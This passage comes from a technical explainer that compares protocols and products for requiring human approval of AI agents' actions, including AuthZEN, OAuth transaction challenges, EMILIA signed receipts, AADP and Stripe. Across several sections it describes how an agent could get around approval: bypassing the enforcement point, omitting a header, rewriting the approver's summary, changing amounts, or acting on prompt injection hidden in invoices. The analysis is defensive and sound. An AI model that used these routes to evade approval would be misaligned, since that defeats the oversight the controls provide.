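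The service therefore has to verify the agent's identity separately. In Section 19.1 of the draft, the subject field identifies the person the agent is acting for, and `client.actor` identifies the agent that makes the call. If Alice instructs a planning agent, which then uses a payment agent, the payment agent is the actor, and the planning agent appears inside the payment agent's entry as the next link back to Alice.

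The service must check that the caller's credentials authorize this entire chain. One way is to use an OAuth access token that names Alice and lists both agents. If the service can't verify the chain, it must reject the request. It may keep unverified details about an actor for the audit record, but it must not base an authorization decision on them.

This gives the service a reliable link from the agent to Alice, which the OASIS profile lacked, but it works only if the enforcement point names Alice as the subject. In McGuinness's essay, the sample request for the second decision names `support-agent-7` as the subject and doesn't mention the engineer it works for. A service that received only this information and compared the approver with the subject would let the engineer approve the agent's request.

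The underlying API doesn't prevent this mistake either. Gazitt and colleagues assume that the decision point trusts the enforcement point to send correct values. That assumption is harder to defend when the agent's own runtime is the enforcement point, as in the CRM example. A separate gateway that takes Alice's identity from her login seems safer.

### Who checks for self-approval?

Section 21.2.2 requires the access request service to check that the approver is eligible before it returns `approved`, including under any rules on self-approval and separation of duties. Approval by an ineligible person doesn't count unless the company's policy explicitly allows the exception and records it.

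This is weaker than a ban on self-approval. The service has to apply the company's restrictions, so a company that has none can let Alice approve her own payment and still follow the draft. The section also doesn't specify whether the service should compare the approver with only the subject or with everybody in the chain.

Okta's access-request product shows how a check like this can fail. Okta, which sells identity-management software, says in *Access Request Expected Reviewer Self-Attestation Behavior* that the product tries to prevent people from approving their own requests, but whether it succeeds depends on how administrators assign approvers. In the support thread *Access Requests* (2024), a customer reported that people could still do so when the approvers were set to "Group Owners", and that a security audit had flagged this. Choosing a group as the approver avoided the problem.

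To catch such a mistake during re-evaluation, the decision point would need to know who approved the request, and the draft doesn't guarantee that it will. Section 12 lists the minimum information that an approval record must contain or let the decision point determine. The list includes the approved subject, the action and resource or a wider scope, the requester, the status and the expiry time, but not the approver.

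The sample proof in the CRM example doesn't identify the approver either. It decodes to an approval identifier, the scope `crm_tools` and an expiry time. A decision point that receives only this can establish that the service approved something, but it can't check whether the approver was Alice.

A company can close this gap without breaking the draft's rules. The service can put the approver's identifier in the signed `state` field, or the decision point can read it from a shared database. The policy can then refuse the call if the approver is Alice or the identifier is missing. An employee number would work better than an email address, for the reasons OASIS gives, and it would reveal less to the enforcement point. The draft doesn't define a field for the approver's identifier, so a service and a decision point from different vendors would have to agree on one.

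This second check would catch a badly configured service, such as one that lets group owners approve their own requests, but not a compromised service, which could record Bob's number when Alice clicked the button. The check still seems worth having for large payments, because configuration mistakes are probably more common than forged records.

A request can be marked `approved` without a person having approved it, and the minimum record doesn't show whether the evaluator was a person. McGuinness lists policy engines, risk-scoring systems and AI reviewers as possible evaluators, and a service can approve a low-risk request immediately. The eligibility rules apply to automated evaluators too. A company that needs Bob's judgment has to require a human approver in the service's settings. For the decision point to check that a person approved the request, the company also has to add that information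 to the approval.

### Who gets the request?

Section 19.1 lets the service choose an approver based on any identity in the chain. The service might send the request to somebody responsible for Alice, to the person responsible for the agent, or to a delegate. McGuinness doesn't prefer any of these.

In the CRM example, the request goes to "the agent's owner", whom the draft doesn't name. If Alice set up the renewal assistant herself, she may be its owner, and the request would come back to her. If the owner works in IT, a second person would review the request but may not know whether a renewal report needs this customer data. Alice's manager would know more about the report but perhaps less about the agent.

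Agents that run on a schedule make this harder. Such an agent may have its own account as the subject, with no person in the chain. The owner who set up the schedule is then arguably the initiator, so the owner's approval wouldn't count as a second person's. The service needs a record of who owns each agent and who configured its tasks, but the profile doesn't define one.

### One approval for a whole class of calls

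The agent in the CRM example asks to use one search tool, but the owner's approval covers the whole class of CRM tools for seven days. The enforcement point attaches the approval to later calls, and the decision point permits them without a new access request.

An agent may discover dozens of tools during a task, and McGuinness warns that reviewers can't keep up if each new permission needs a person's attention. He expects broad approvals to reduce the number of approval cycles "by orders of magnitude". Fewer requests might also give reviewers more time for each one.

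The drawback is that the owner judges a category of calls in advance and never sees most of them. The stated reason for the request is a report about one customer, ACME-1042, but the approval isn't limited to that customer. The example doesn't list the tools in the class. If the class includes a tool that exports or deletes customer records, the owner has approved that tool too, perhaps without realising it. The approval also lasts two and a half hours longer than the agent's runtime requested.

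Whether the owner understood all this depends on the approval screen. A screen that shows only "search accounts" would mislead the owner, and listing every tool in the class would be much better. The profile lets the company decide what the screen shows.

Re-evaluation limits some of the damage. The decision point still checks every call against current policy, so it can refuse deletions even if the approval covers them, and the company can revoke the approval before the seven days are over. But these checks apply rules written in advance, so they don't replace a person who looks at a particular call and notices something odd.

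This may be a reasonable trade for searches if the data isn't too sensitive, but it would undermine maker-checker for payments. Suppose Bob approves the €18,000 invoice, the service records his approval as covering all supplier payments for a week, and the agent then makes fifty more. An auditor who samples those payments would find Alice listed as the initiator and Bob as the approver each time, so the control would appear to have worked even though Bob saw only the first invoice.

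A company has to choose this broad scope deliberately. An approval covers only the subject, action, resource and relevant context of the original denial unless the service or the decision point records something else. Companies could keep this default for payments and deletions and use class approvals for tools that only read data.

The profile also lets the enforcement point put several denied calls into one access request, which suits Alice's monthly invoices. Each call gets its own status and approval. Bob could open a single request with twelve invoices, approve eleven and reject the one with an unfamiliar account number. The enforcement point would then request a new decision on each of the eleven before paying it.

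## The OAuth transaction challenge: the called service demands the approval

The AuthZEN profile protects Alice's payment only if the agent's call passes through the company's enforcement point. If the agent has credentials for the bank and bypasses the enforcement point, the bank receives an ordinary payment request and has no reason to wait for Bob's approval. The bank can prevent this by requiring the approval itself.

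Banks and other online services commonly control access with OAuth 2.0, in which an authorization server issues access tokens that an application (the client) presents to a service (the protected resource). A token can show that the caller may use a payment service, but it usually can't show that anyone agreed to a particular payment. OAuth already has ways to ask a user for more proof, but they weren't designed to involve a second person.

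### Step-up authentication: the same user logs in again

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, published RFC 9470, a standard for step-up authentication, in September 2023. The standard, *OAuth Auth Challenge* (2023), gives the example of an online shop that requires a stronger login when an item's price exceeds a threshold. The shop sets the threshold by its own method, which isn't visible to the authorization server.

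A service can make two demands. The parameter `acr_values` lists the kinds of login it accepts, such as one with a hardware key, and `max_age` sets how many seconds may have passed since the user last logged in. A draft of the standard from June 2023, the IETF's *OAuth Authn Challenge* (2023), describes the flow:

1. The client sends a request with its access token.
2. The service finds that the login behind the token was too weak or too long ago. It refuses the request and returns its demands.
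3. The client sends the user's browser to the authorization server and passes on the demands.
4. The user logs in again, and the client repeats its request with a new token.

The refusal in step 2 uses `insufficient_user_authentication`, an error code the IETF created for this purpose. The bank can use it to demand a particular login method or a more recent login, but not to name another person. If the bank asks for a hardware key, Alice touches hers and the payment goes out. This helps stop a thief who has stolen her session, but Alice can still make the payment alone.

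If Bob logs in at the prompt instead, the new token represents Bob, and nothing links his login to Alice's payment. The token also isn't tied to one payment, so the agent could use it for others until it expires.

### CIBA: a prompt on another device

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which the AuthZEN section compared with the approval profile, can reach a person who isn't using the application. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, distinguish a consumption device, where the user interacts with the application, from an authentication device, where the user logs in and consents. The client sends the authorization server a user's identifier, and the server prompts that user, typically on a phone. Nobody has to do anything on the consumption device, as Apereo's *OpenID Connect* explains.

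The person with the phone can be someone other than the requester. Curity's *Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA)* describes the usual case, in which the same user is at both devices. But Authrim, identity software that implements CIBA, lists call centres among the uses, where an employee starts the request and the customer confirms it on their own phone. Similarly, when Alice's agent tries to make a payment, a client could send Bob's identifier to have Bob approve it.

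The problem is that CIBA returns an access token for Bob, so to the bank it looks as if Bob is making the payment, and Alice doesn't appear. Her agent may also be able to use Bob's token for other things, which is arguably worse than having no approval step. Bob's prompt is another weakness, because CIBA lets the client supply a short message for it. If the client takes that message from the agent, Bob decides based on the agent's wording.

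### A challenge for one transaction

*OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for the service to demand approval of one specific operation. Brian Campbell also co-wrote the step-up standard and CIBA, and his co-author Karl McGuinness wrote the AuthZEN profile.

The proposal is at an early stage. The first version, Rosomakho's *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (2026), dates from 3 May and returned a "transaction token". The June version replaced this with an ordinary access token so that services can use the token checks they already have. It is an individual submission that the IETF's OAuth working group has not adopted. The IETF (2026) lists slides on the proposal for the group's session on 23 July.

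In *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, DeCock (2026), who follows these standards for the software company Duende, called the transaction challenge "an early draft" in August. He cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed to the IETF's OAuth group. The June version of the transaction challenge seems to be the latest, and the subject lines on the group's mailing list from 5 to 12 November don't mention a new one. The June version expires on 27 December 2026 unless its authors replace it.

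The draft's main example is a payment of £5,000 to a company called Example Ltd. If Alice's agent makes this payment, the roles are as follows:

| Role in the draft | In Alice's payment |
|---|---|
| Protected resource | The bank's payment service |
| Agent | Alice's purchasing agent |
| Client | The application through which Alice uses the agent |
| Authorization server | A server that the bank trusts to obtain approvals |
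| Approving party | Bob |

The flow has ten steps:

1. The agent asks the bank to make the payment and presents its usual access token.
2. The bank determines that this payment needs an approval of its own.
3. The bank refuses the request with the error `transaction_authorization_required` and attaches a signed challenge.
4. The agent passes the challenge to the client.
5. The client checks the challenge and sends it to the authorization server.
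6. The authorization server checks it too, decides who must approve, and asks Bob.
7. Bob approves, and the server issues an access token for this payment to the client.
8. The client gives the token to the agent.
9. The agent repeats its request with the new token.
10. The bank checks the token and makes the payment.

An agent announces that it can handle challenges by adding the header `Accept-Txn-Challenge: ?1` to its requests. The bank may send a challenge only to agents that include this header or that it already knows support the draft. Rosomakho and colleagues don't specify what the bank should do with other agents. An ordinary refusal is the safe choice, because if the bank waived the approval, an agent could avoid needing Bob's approval by leaving out the header.

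While Bob decides, the client polls the server for the result, by default every five seconds. In the draft's examples, the request expires after five minutes. That may be enough if Bob has his phone in his hand, but a company whose managers take three days to answer needs a much longer limit. The server should also set a longer polling interval in that case, because at the default rate the client would poll more than 50,000 times in three days.

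### What the bank signs

The challenge for the £5,000 payment has these main fields:

| Field | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The bank's payment service, which created the challenge |
| `aud` | The authorization server that should handle it |
| `exp` | An expiry time, 300 seconds after the bank creates the challenge |
| `txn` | A transaction identifier, which has to appear again in the token that comes back |
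| `authorization_details` | The operation: start a payment of £5,000 to Example Ltd |
| `reason` | A sentence telling people that this payment needs approval |
| `act` (optional) | An identifier for the agent |

The `authorization_details` field uses a format called Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), an existing OAuth standard for describing exactly what a client wants to do.

The example identifies the recipient only by name. In a common invoice fraud, the fraudster keeps the supplier's name but changes the account number, and Bob couldn't detect that from this challenge. A bank that adopts the draft should put the recipient's account number in `authorization_details`, because the approval covers only what that field describes.

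### Why the agent may relay the challenge but not rewrite it

Agents read invoices, emails and web pages, any of which can contain text written to manipulate an agent. A forged invoice might lead Alice's agent to describe a payment to a stranger as a routine renewal. An agent can also summarise a payment badly without any attack. If Bob saw only the agent's summary, he might approve one payment while the bank made another.

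Rosomakho and colleagues therefore require the agent to pass on the challenge unchanged and not substitute its own description. The agent may add an explanation, but the client must treat it as advisory. The client and the authorization server must each verify the bank's signature with the bank's public key before displaying the challenge or basing a decision on it. If the agent has changed £5,000 to £50, this check fails.

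The agent could instead swap the challenge for a genuine one about a different payment. This would gain it little, because Bob would see that payment's details and the resulting token would work only for that payment. When one agent delegates work to another, every agent in the chain has to relay the challenge unchanged.

The authorization server must not base Bob's approval screen on the agent's description either. It should take the information from the signed challenge, the bank's records of the transaction, or another authenticated source. This is stricter than the AuthZEN profile's CRM example, where the approver may be reading a justification the agent wrote. DeCock considers the change important because "human approval" today often means the agent asks for confirmation locally, and the service can't verify the answer.

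A signature proves what the bank was ready to do, but not that the payment is legitimate. The name "Example Ltd" comes from the agent's own request, so a manipulated agent could supply a false name and the bank might sign it. The bank also doesn't know why Alice is paying. Bob probably needs the invoice to judge that, and he should get it from the company's accounting system rather than from the agent.

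### The token that comes back

The new token must contain the transaction identifier and the approved details. The authorization server may narrow those details but not broaden them, so it can't turn Bob's approval into a week of access to a whole class of tools, which the AuthZEN profile would allow. Bob therefore gets more approval requests, but he sees each payment.

In the example, the token lasts two minutes. Before paying, the bank has to check that the right server issued the token, that the token hasn't expired, and that its transaction identifier and details match the payment. Unlike AuthZEN, the draft doesn't require a separate policy re-evaluation, though the bank can run its usual checks when the agent repeats the request.

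Rosomakho and colleagues recommend that services accept such a token only once when the operation is high-impact or when repeating it would have a further effect, as with a payment. A bank that follows this advice has to remember which tokens it has accepted. The recommendation improves on the AuthZEN profile, which sets no limit on the number of uses, but services are not required to follow it.

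They also recommend tokens that work only for the holder of a particular cryptographic key, so a stolen token would be useless without that key. They don't explain how to do this when the client obtains the token but the agent presents it.

If the challenge names the agent in `act`, the authorization server has to tie the token to that agent, and the bank has to check that the agent matches. This prevents an experimental agent from using an approval that Bob gave for a well-tested one, which AuthZEN's binding token can't do by itself. The protection depends on the bank including `act`, which the draft recommends when the agent's identity matters to the decision.

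### Who chooses the approver?

Section 4.6 leaves the choice of approver to the authorization server's "local policy". The approver can be the user behind the original request, another resource owner, an administrator, an organisational workflow or another policy authority. The draft does not require the approver to be a different person from the initiator, so a server that sends the £5,000 payment back to Alice for confirmation complies with it.

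The draft's introduction covers different situations. In one, an agent acts for a user and the service requires explicit approval before a sensitive action, which could come from the same user. In another, the agent needs access to something that belongs to someone else, so the approver is a second person, the owner. A third is organisational approval, for example before a team releases new software or sends data outside the company. The protocol is the same in all of these, and the token looks the same whether Alice or Bob approved the action of Alice's agent.

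As in the AuthZEN profile, the approver might not be a person. The draft's definition includes a "policy authority", which can be a policy decision point, and section 5.2 allows the server to issue a token immediately if it needs no further interaction. Here too, the company has to configure the server to ask Bob.

A server needs the initiator's identity to rule out self-approval, but the challenge may not contain it. None of the required fields identifies Alice. In the example, `act` identifies only the agent, and the client's message to the server adds only the client's own identifier.

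The server may already know Alice's identity, for example because it issued the agent's original token. But the bank can send the challenge to a different server. In that case the bank should add Alice's identity to the challenge, which it can do only if the agent's original token identifies her and not just the company.

To reach the approver, the server can return a web address where the approval continues, but the client may show this address to its user, Alice. If Bob has to approve, the server must make whoever opens the page log in and must turn Alice away, because otherwise she could approve her own payment.

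### Can the bank verify that two people were involved?

Under the current draft, the token proves to the bank that an authorization server treated the payment as approved, but not who approved it. The token has no required field for the approver, and the draft doesn't require the bank to check the approver's identity. If the server uses the common JSON Web Token format for access tokens, the token also has a subject field, but the draft doesn't specify whether it should identify Alice or Bob.

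The bank can't easily require a second person either. It could state the requirement in `reason`, but software can't be expected to enforce a requirement written as a sentence. It could add its own field, perhaps `different_approver`, but a server must ignore fields it doesn't understand unless its local policy requires otherwise. A server that doesn't support the field might therefore ignore the requirement and ask Alice to approve.

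Putting the demand inside `authorization_details` seems safer, because the RAR standard requires servers to reject details that contain unknown fields. The bank and the server's operator would still have to agree on what the field means.

The bank does have one strong means of control, its choice of authorization server. The draft requires it to select a server that it trusts to evaluate the challenge. The bank could run this server itself and use its own list of the people who may approve payments from the company's account. If it relies on the company's server instead, a configuration mistake that the bank can't see might let Alice approve her own payments.

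The draft lets particular industries or groups of services define additional fields, which could close most of the gap. The challenge would include Alice's employee number, the token would include both hers and Bob's, and the bank would refuse the payment if either number was missing or the two were the same. The bank would still depend on the server to report accurately that Bob approved, unless Bob also signed the approval with a key that the server doesn't control.

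## Signed approval receipts: proof of who approved which action

With the OAuth transaction challenge, the bank has to trust an authorization server's report that Bob approved Alice's payment. Bob could instead sign the approval with a key that only he holds, and the bank could check his signature itself. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) defines a format for such signed approvals as part of the EMILIA Protocol (EP).

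A second proposal, *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026), covers the messages around an approval rather than the signature. It takes the idea of obligations from XACML and adds expiring approvals and a report after each action.

Both are Internet-Drafts that individuals submitted to the IETF, and no working group has adopted either. Iman Schrock works for EMILIA Protocol, Inc., and Shamik Saha is an independent author. The latest versions seem to be EP's version 12, from 16 August 2026, and AADP's version 02, from September. EP's "Standards Track" label reflects only its author's intention, and the IETF's status page for the draft lists no publication stream.

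### How Bob signs one payment

EP starts with an action object, a JSON description of a single operation. For Alice's payment, it would contain the amount, the recipient's account, the agent's identifier, the policy that applies and the time of the request. Software writes the object in a standard form and calculates its hash, a process similar to the one used for AuthZEN's binding tokens when a request is denied.

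An orchestrator, the service that sends approval requests to approvers, puts this hash into an authorization context, which Bob will sign. This is a shortened version of the draft's example, adapted to Alice's payment:

```
{
  "action_hash": "sha256:9f2c...",
  "policy_hash": "sha256:77ab...",
  "initiator": "ep:entity:purchasing-agent",
  "approver": "ep:approver:bob",
  "audience": "https://payments.bank.example",
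  "authorization_instance": "b64u:Q0ND...",
  "issued_at": "2026-06-09T17:21:05Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-06-09T17:36:05Z"
}
```

The `audience` is the service that may accept the approval, so the agent can't use Bob's signature at another bank. The `authorization_instance` is a random value that identifies this attempt and must be issued by the bank or a component it trusts. The example allows 15 minutes for both the signature and the payment.

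Bob's device must build its approval screen from the action object, not from a separate description such as the agent's summary. The agent can add a reason of up to 280 characters, and the screen must label this reason as an unverified claim.

If Bob agrees, he unlocks his key with a fingerprint or PIN and signs the hash of the context. Schrock recommends WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, with the key stored on Bob's phone or a security key. The orchestrator's operator never holds the key and so can't forge Bob's signature. Bob also signs refusals, so an auditor has equally strong evidence that he rejected a payment.

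The draft also describes older systems in which the operator holds the key and signs for Bob after he logs in. Such a signature proves only that the operator reported Bob's approval, and new systems should avoid this arrangement.

The bank receives the signed context and the full action object in a bundle. It recalculates the hashes, checks Bob's signature against a directory of approvers' keys, and confirms that the current policy makes him an approver for this payment. It also evaluates the policy again and refuses the approval if the policy's hash has changed since the orchestrator prepared the context, even if the edit was harmless.

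The check returns `SATISFIED`, `REFUSE` or `INDETERMINATE`. `INDETERMINATE` covers cases such as an unreachable key directory and doesn't count as approval. `SATISFIED` means the evidence is good, but the bank or its authorization server still decides whether to permit the payment.

Before paying, the bank marks the authorization as used, in a way that stops two simultaneous requests from both succeeding. It must reject any later attempt to use the same approval, whereas the transaction challenge only recommends single use. The protection covers only systems that share the record of used authorizations, so a bank with two separate payment systems could still pay twice.

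The orchestrator then combines the signed approval, the record of its use and proof that the receipt appears in a log. An auditor who has the right public keys can check this receipt offline, even if the orchestrator no longer exists. The offline check can't show whether the company has since revoked Bob's key.

### If the agent changes the amount

Suppose Bob approves a payment of €18,000 and the agent then submits one for €81,000. If the agent changed the amount in the action object, the object's hash no longer matches the one Bob signed, and the bank refuses the payment. If the agent changed only the payment instruction, the bank has to compare the instruction with the action object before it pays. In either case, the agent needs a new signature from Bob to pay €81,000.

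The technical checks don't catch a change made before Bob signs. If the agent proposes €81,000 from the start, the hash covers that amount, and every check passes once Bob approves it. Bob has to notice the error himself.

Bob may not have the information he needs. To keep the recipient's account number private, the draft's sample action object contains only a hash of it. A screen built from that object can't show Bob the number, so he couldn't detect the invoice fraud described earlier. For payments above a threshold the company chooses, Schrock requires a second display of the amount and the recipient's identifiers, from a source the orchestrator's operator doesn't control. For example, the bank could send these details to Bob's phone.

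All of this assumes that the bank checks the bundle. The draft also allows a gateway between the agent and the bank to check it, but anyone who controls the gateway's code can bypass the check. In the weakest arrangement, the receipt is only a record for auditors, and the payment goes ahead whether or not Bob signed.

### Can Bob approve his own agent's payment?

EP's `SelfApprovalImpossible` rule forbids the initiator of an action from approving it. However, the draft uses "initiator" to mean whatever proposes the action, typically the agent, not the person behind it.

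Bob, who may approve large payments, can therefore sign for one that his own agent proposes. Alice could likewise approve her own payment in the Cedar example when the agent was the principal. Schrock has checked the ban on self-approval in formal models, but a proof that the agent can't approve its own action wouldn't stop Bob from approving it.

A company can prevent this by naming Bob as the initiator, but it has to use the same identifier for him in both fields. In the draft's examples, initiators' identifiers begin with `ep:entity:` and approvers' with `ep:approver:`, so a simple comparison would never find a match. The company's policy could also leave Bob off the list of approvers for his own agent's payments. Both solutions require a reliable record of whom the agent works for. An optional field called `agent_binding` can refer to such a record, but verifiers must not treat the field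 as proof.

Requiring two signatures is a simpler safeguard. A companion draft, *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026), defines how to check several approvals of the same action. By default, each signature must come from a different person on a list of eligible approvers and use a different key. Bob can then sign once for his own agent's payment, but another manager must also sign. The drawback is that payments Bob had nothing to do with also need an extra signature.

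A company can also require signatures in a fixed order, such as having the finance director sign only after a manager has approved. Schrock admits that earlier versions didn't prove this order, because the approvers could sign in reverse and the software could rearrange the results. Since September, the draft has offered a stricter option in which each later approver signs a hash of the previous approver's completed signature.

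### What the signature doesn't prove

Bob's signature shows that this context was signed with a key enrolled under his name. The link between that key and Bob depends on the directory. If the orchestrator's operator controls the directory, it can enroll its own key under Bob's name and sign as him. EP therefore requires the directory to be signed with a key the company controls.

An employee could use the same trick. If Alice manages the company's directory, she could enroll a second phone of her own as Bob's. The rule requiring different keys wouldn't stop her, because each phone has its own key. When the orchestrator's operator runs the directory, EP requires a company administrator or several existing approvers to also sign each new entry. EP doesn't clearly require this when the company runs the directory itself, but it seems worth doing then too.

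Someone who steals a signing key could sign an approval today and date it last month. An offline check can't detect the false date from the signature alone. It also needs outside evidence of when the signature existed, such as an independent timestamp.

Even a genuine signature doesn't show that Bob read the request. Schrock says the "gravest risk" is that an approver signs one action while believing it to be another. For example, faulty or malicious software could display €1,800 while Bob signs €18,000. Earlier versions claimed that a receipt proved the display was accurate. Arun Thallapelly, who is drafting a related token format, pointed out that nobody can check this later unless the evidence covers what the device displayed.

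Schrock withdrew the claim and added an optional hash of the displayed content. The hash can reveal a mismatch if the bank trusts the software that recorded the display, but it can't prove that Bob understood what he saw or was free to refuse.

Outside testing of EP is limited. A separately written verifier passed 164 test cases in July 2026, before Schrock added the bundle format in August. The project wrote the bundle's only verifier and all 27 of its test cases, so the bundle, which a bank would check before paying, has had no independent test. The project's software also doesn't yet apply the rule that downgrades a directory signed only by the orchestrator's operator.

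### AADP's "propose" verdict

AADP uses a third verdict, called `propose`, to ask for approval. In an example from the August version, Saha describes a payment of €4,000:

1. The enforcement point sends the payment to the decision point in a `decide` request.
2. The decision point returns `propose` with the approval identifier `apr-77`. It would normally let an agent make such payments within a budget, but a stricter rule for this kind of action requires a person's approval.
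3. A person approves `apr-77` before its deadline.
4. The enforcement point sends a new `decide` request that includes `apr-77`.
5. The decision point evaluates the policy again and returns `permit`, with obligations to make the payment by a certain time and report the result.
6. The enforcement point makes the payment and reports success.

AADP attaches obligations only to permits, and the enforcement point doesn't receive a permit until somebody has approved the payment, so the approval requirement isn't an obligation. The enforcement point must also refuse to act if it receives a verdict or an obligation it doesn't recognise. This rule removes the main danger of a third verdict and rules out XACML's permit-biased enforcement points. *An Enforcement-Point Profile for Authorization Receipts* (Schrock, 2026) uses a similar verdict called `allow_with_signoff`.

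The decision point must check the payment's details against the policy's limits before it asks for approval. This avoids some of the wasted requests that the Cedar policy could cause.

Each approval works once. The decision point marks it as used when it decides the new request, apparently even if it refuses. The new request must be for an action "equivalent" to the one the person approved, but the rule doesn't define "equivalent". A change from €18,000 to €81,000 should clearly fail, but each developer has to decide how to compare the details.

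AADP also lets the decision point evaluate its stored copy of the original request as soon as somebody approves it, so the agent cannot change the details in between. But AADP trusts the enforcement point to make the payment it described, so a compromised enforcement point could get a permit for €18,000 and pay €81,000.

### The report that closes the exchange

After every permit, the enforcement point must send exactly one report giving the outcome as `success`, `failure`, `timeout` or `not_attempted`. The decision point links the report to the permit in a record that nobody may edit or delete. The record must also identify the policy that produced each decision.

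This two-phase exchange helps if the enforcement point crashes while the bank is processing a payment. After a restart, it may have no record of whether the money went out. It must not retry unless it can establish that the payment didn't happen. Otherwise it reports `timeout` and leaves the matter to the bank or a human operator. A single-use approval can't prevent a duplicate payment here, because the duplicate would come from repeating a call that the decision point had already permitted.

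If no report arrives, the permit stays unresolved and its share of the budget stays reserved until the permit's deadline passes. The decision point then records that the permit expired and releases the money.

AADP requires the decision point to record who approved a payment and when, but it doesn't require the approver's signature. Since September, Saha has allowed an entry to cite an outside approval document by its hash and record the result of checking it. That document could be an EP bundle. Bob's signature would then show which payment he approved, and AADP's record would show whether the enforcement point reported making the payment.

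As of August, the reference implementation, an open-source Python program called onedoor, used the stored-request method. Nobody had yet tested the version in which the enforcement point sends the approval identifier back. One of the five enforcement points written for onedoor sent its report when it received the permit instead of after the action, so its reports of success don't show that the action took place.

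### Who may approve in AADP?

AADP requires separate credentials for requesting decisions and for approving actions, so an agent's software can't approve a payment with the credential it uses to request one. But AADP doesn't require the approver to be a different person from the one whose agent made the request. Alice could approve her own agent's payment if she had an approver's credential.

The decision point may have no information that Alice is involved, because a `decide` request has no field for her identity. The request's `source` field can indicate that it came from a language model, but the enforcement point fills in that field, and the decision point must not rely on it. As with the Cedar policy, a company that wants to exclude Alice has to supply her identity from an authenticated source.

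The approver's credential also needs narrower powers. AADP's minimum setup has only two roles, and the one that approves payments can also reload the policy and operate the emergency stop. If Bob can edit the policy files as well, he could raise the €10,000 threshold and let his own agent's payments through without approval. A company should give approvers a third role that can only approve or refuse.

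## Stripe and GitHub: may the person behind the agent approve its action?

Most of the specifications described so far let each company decide whether Alice may approve her own agent's payment, but a finished product has to settle the question. Stripe, which processes online payments, treats an agent as separate from the person who runs the account, so someone who runs a business alone may approve what their own agent does. But on GitHub, where software developers store and review code, the approval of a developer who asked the Copilot agent to write code doesn't count toward the number a project requires.

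Stripe itself moves the money and GitHub itself merges the code, so neither approval depends on a separate gateway that an agent might bypass.

### What Stripe's rules can cover

A Stripe approval rule applies to one kind of action, such as creating a refund, and lists the people who may approve it. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* explains that an administrator can limit a rule to amounts above a threshold, to actions by team members or by agents, or to cases where too many requests arrive within a set time. The administrator can combine these conditions with "and" or "or". The limit on the number of requests helps against an agent that splits a €600 refund into ten refunds of €60. A rule can also block an action instead of sending it to a reviewer.

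Stripe recognises an agent by its API key, the secret string that software sends with each request. When someone creates a key with restricted permissions, Stripe asks what the key is for, and choosing "Authorizing agent access to your account" tags it as an agent's key. According to Stripe's *API keys*, a tagged key works like any other restricted key, except that it is automatically subject to approval rules. When a company creates its first tagged key, Stripe adds default rules, which the company can change or delete.

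| Action | Can a rule cover team members? | Default rule for agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Refund a customer | Yes | Yes |
| Cancel a subscription | Yes | Yes |
| Create a subscription | Yes | No |
| Start collecting a payment from a customer | Yes | No |
| Create a credit note or change a customer's balance | Yes | No |
| Add, change or delete a bank account | Yes | No |
| Invite an administrator | Yes | No |
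| Create, change or delete an approval rule | Yes | No |
| Make an outbound payment or transfer | No | Yes |
| Pay out the Stripe balance | No | Yes |
| Convert currency | No | Yes |

According to Stripe's page on API keys, the default rules also cover "account configuration changes", but the list on its approvals page doesn't include any. A company that wants a person to approve an agent's changes to bank accounts should therefore check its settings and probably add that rule itself.

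The tag also depends on whoever creates the key. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* warns that any person, agent or system with an account's ordinary secret key can do anything in that account. If Alice pastes that key into her agent's settings, Stripe can't recognise the caller as an agent, and the default rules don't apply.

### One refund, from request to approval

Suppose Alice's company also sells spare parts online, and she runs a support agent with a tagged key. An administrator has set the default refund rule to apply above €500 and named Bob as the reviewer. A customer returns a faulty pump that cost €640.

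1. The agent asks Stripe to refund €640.
2. Stripe finds that the rule applies, holds the refund and returns the error `approval_required`. It also creates an approval request, so the agent doesn't have to submit one.
3. The agent's software adds a reason to the approval request, such as "Customer returned a faulty pump". This step is optional.
4. Bob gets an email, opens the request in Stripe's web dashboard or mobile app, and approves it.
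5. Stripe makes the refund and notifies the company's software that it succeeded.

If Bob denies the request, Stripe discards the refund. If he does nothing, the request expires after 14 days. Stripe emails Bob only because the rule names him individually. If the administrator had chosen a role instead, such as Administrator, Stripe wouldn't have emailed anyone, and the request could easily have gone unnoticed.

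After Bob approves the refund, Stripe completes the original action without a new request from the agent, so the agent can't change €640 to €6,400 after Bob has looked at it. This is a simple form of approval binding. But Stripe doesn't describe any re-evaluation like the one the AuthZEN profile requires, so Bob might approve the refund on the thirteenth day, after Alice has already compensated the customer by bank transfer.

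The developer has to make the agent wait when it receives `approval_required`. An agent that treats it as an ordinary failure and retries might create several approval requests for the same refund, and Bob could approve two of them. Stripe sends a notification when a request is approved, denied or expires, so the agent can wait for one of those. Stripe reports the refund's success separately, because an approved refund can still fail.

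An agent that has only an API key seems unable to approve any request, including the refund. An August 2026 test version of Stripe's PHP library added functions to list, read, update and cancel approval requests, but none to approve them. An agent that controls a reviewer's logged-in browser might be able to approve one. Bob may also be reading a reason that the agent wrote, as in the AuthZEN example.

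### When one person runs the account

Erin runs an online shop alone. Stripe requires the approver to be different from the requester, so if a rule covered Erin's own refunds, nobody could approve them. Stripe therefore lets one-person accounts save approval rules only for agent keys. Its stated reason is that "an agent API key is an independent actor from the administrator of the account".

This is true in that the agent can do things Erin didn't intend, such as misreading an email and refunding the wrong customer, or following instructions that a fraudster hid in a message. Erin can stop the refund if she sees the request before the money leaves. Stripe presents the rules as a safeguard against agents' mistakes, unexpected behaviour and hallucinations, and Erin is a good reviewer for that purpose because she knows her customers and orders. The money is also her own, so barring her from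 approving refunds wouldn't protect anyone from her.

But the agent isn't independent of Erin in the way maker-checker requires. She created the key, chose its permissions and wrote the agent's instructions. If she tells the agent to refund a friend and then approves the refund, Stripe receives a request from one identity and an approval from another. Stripe calls this two-party approval, which is accurate only if the agent counts as a party, because Erin made both decisions.

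### The same rule in a larger company

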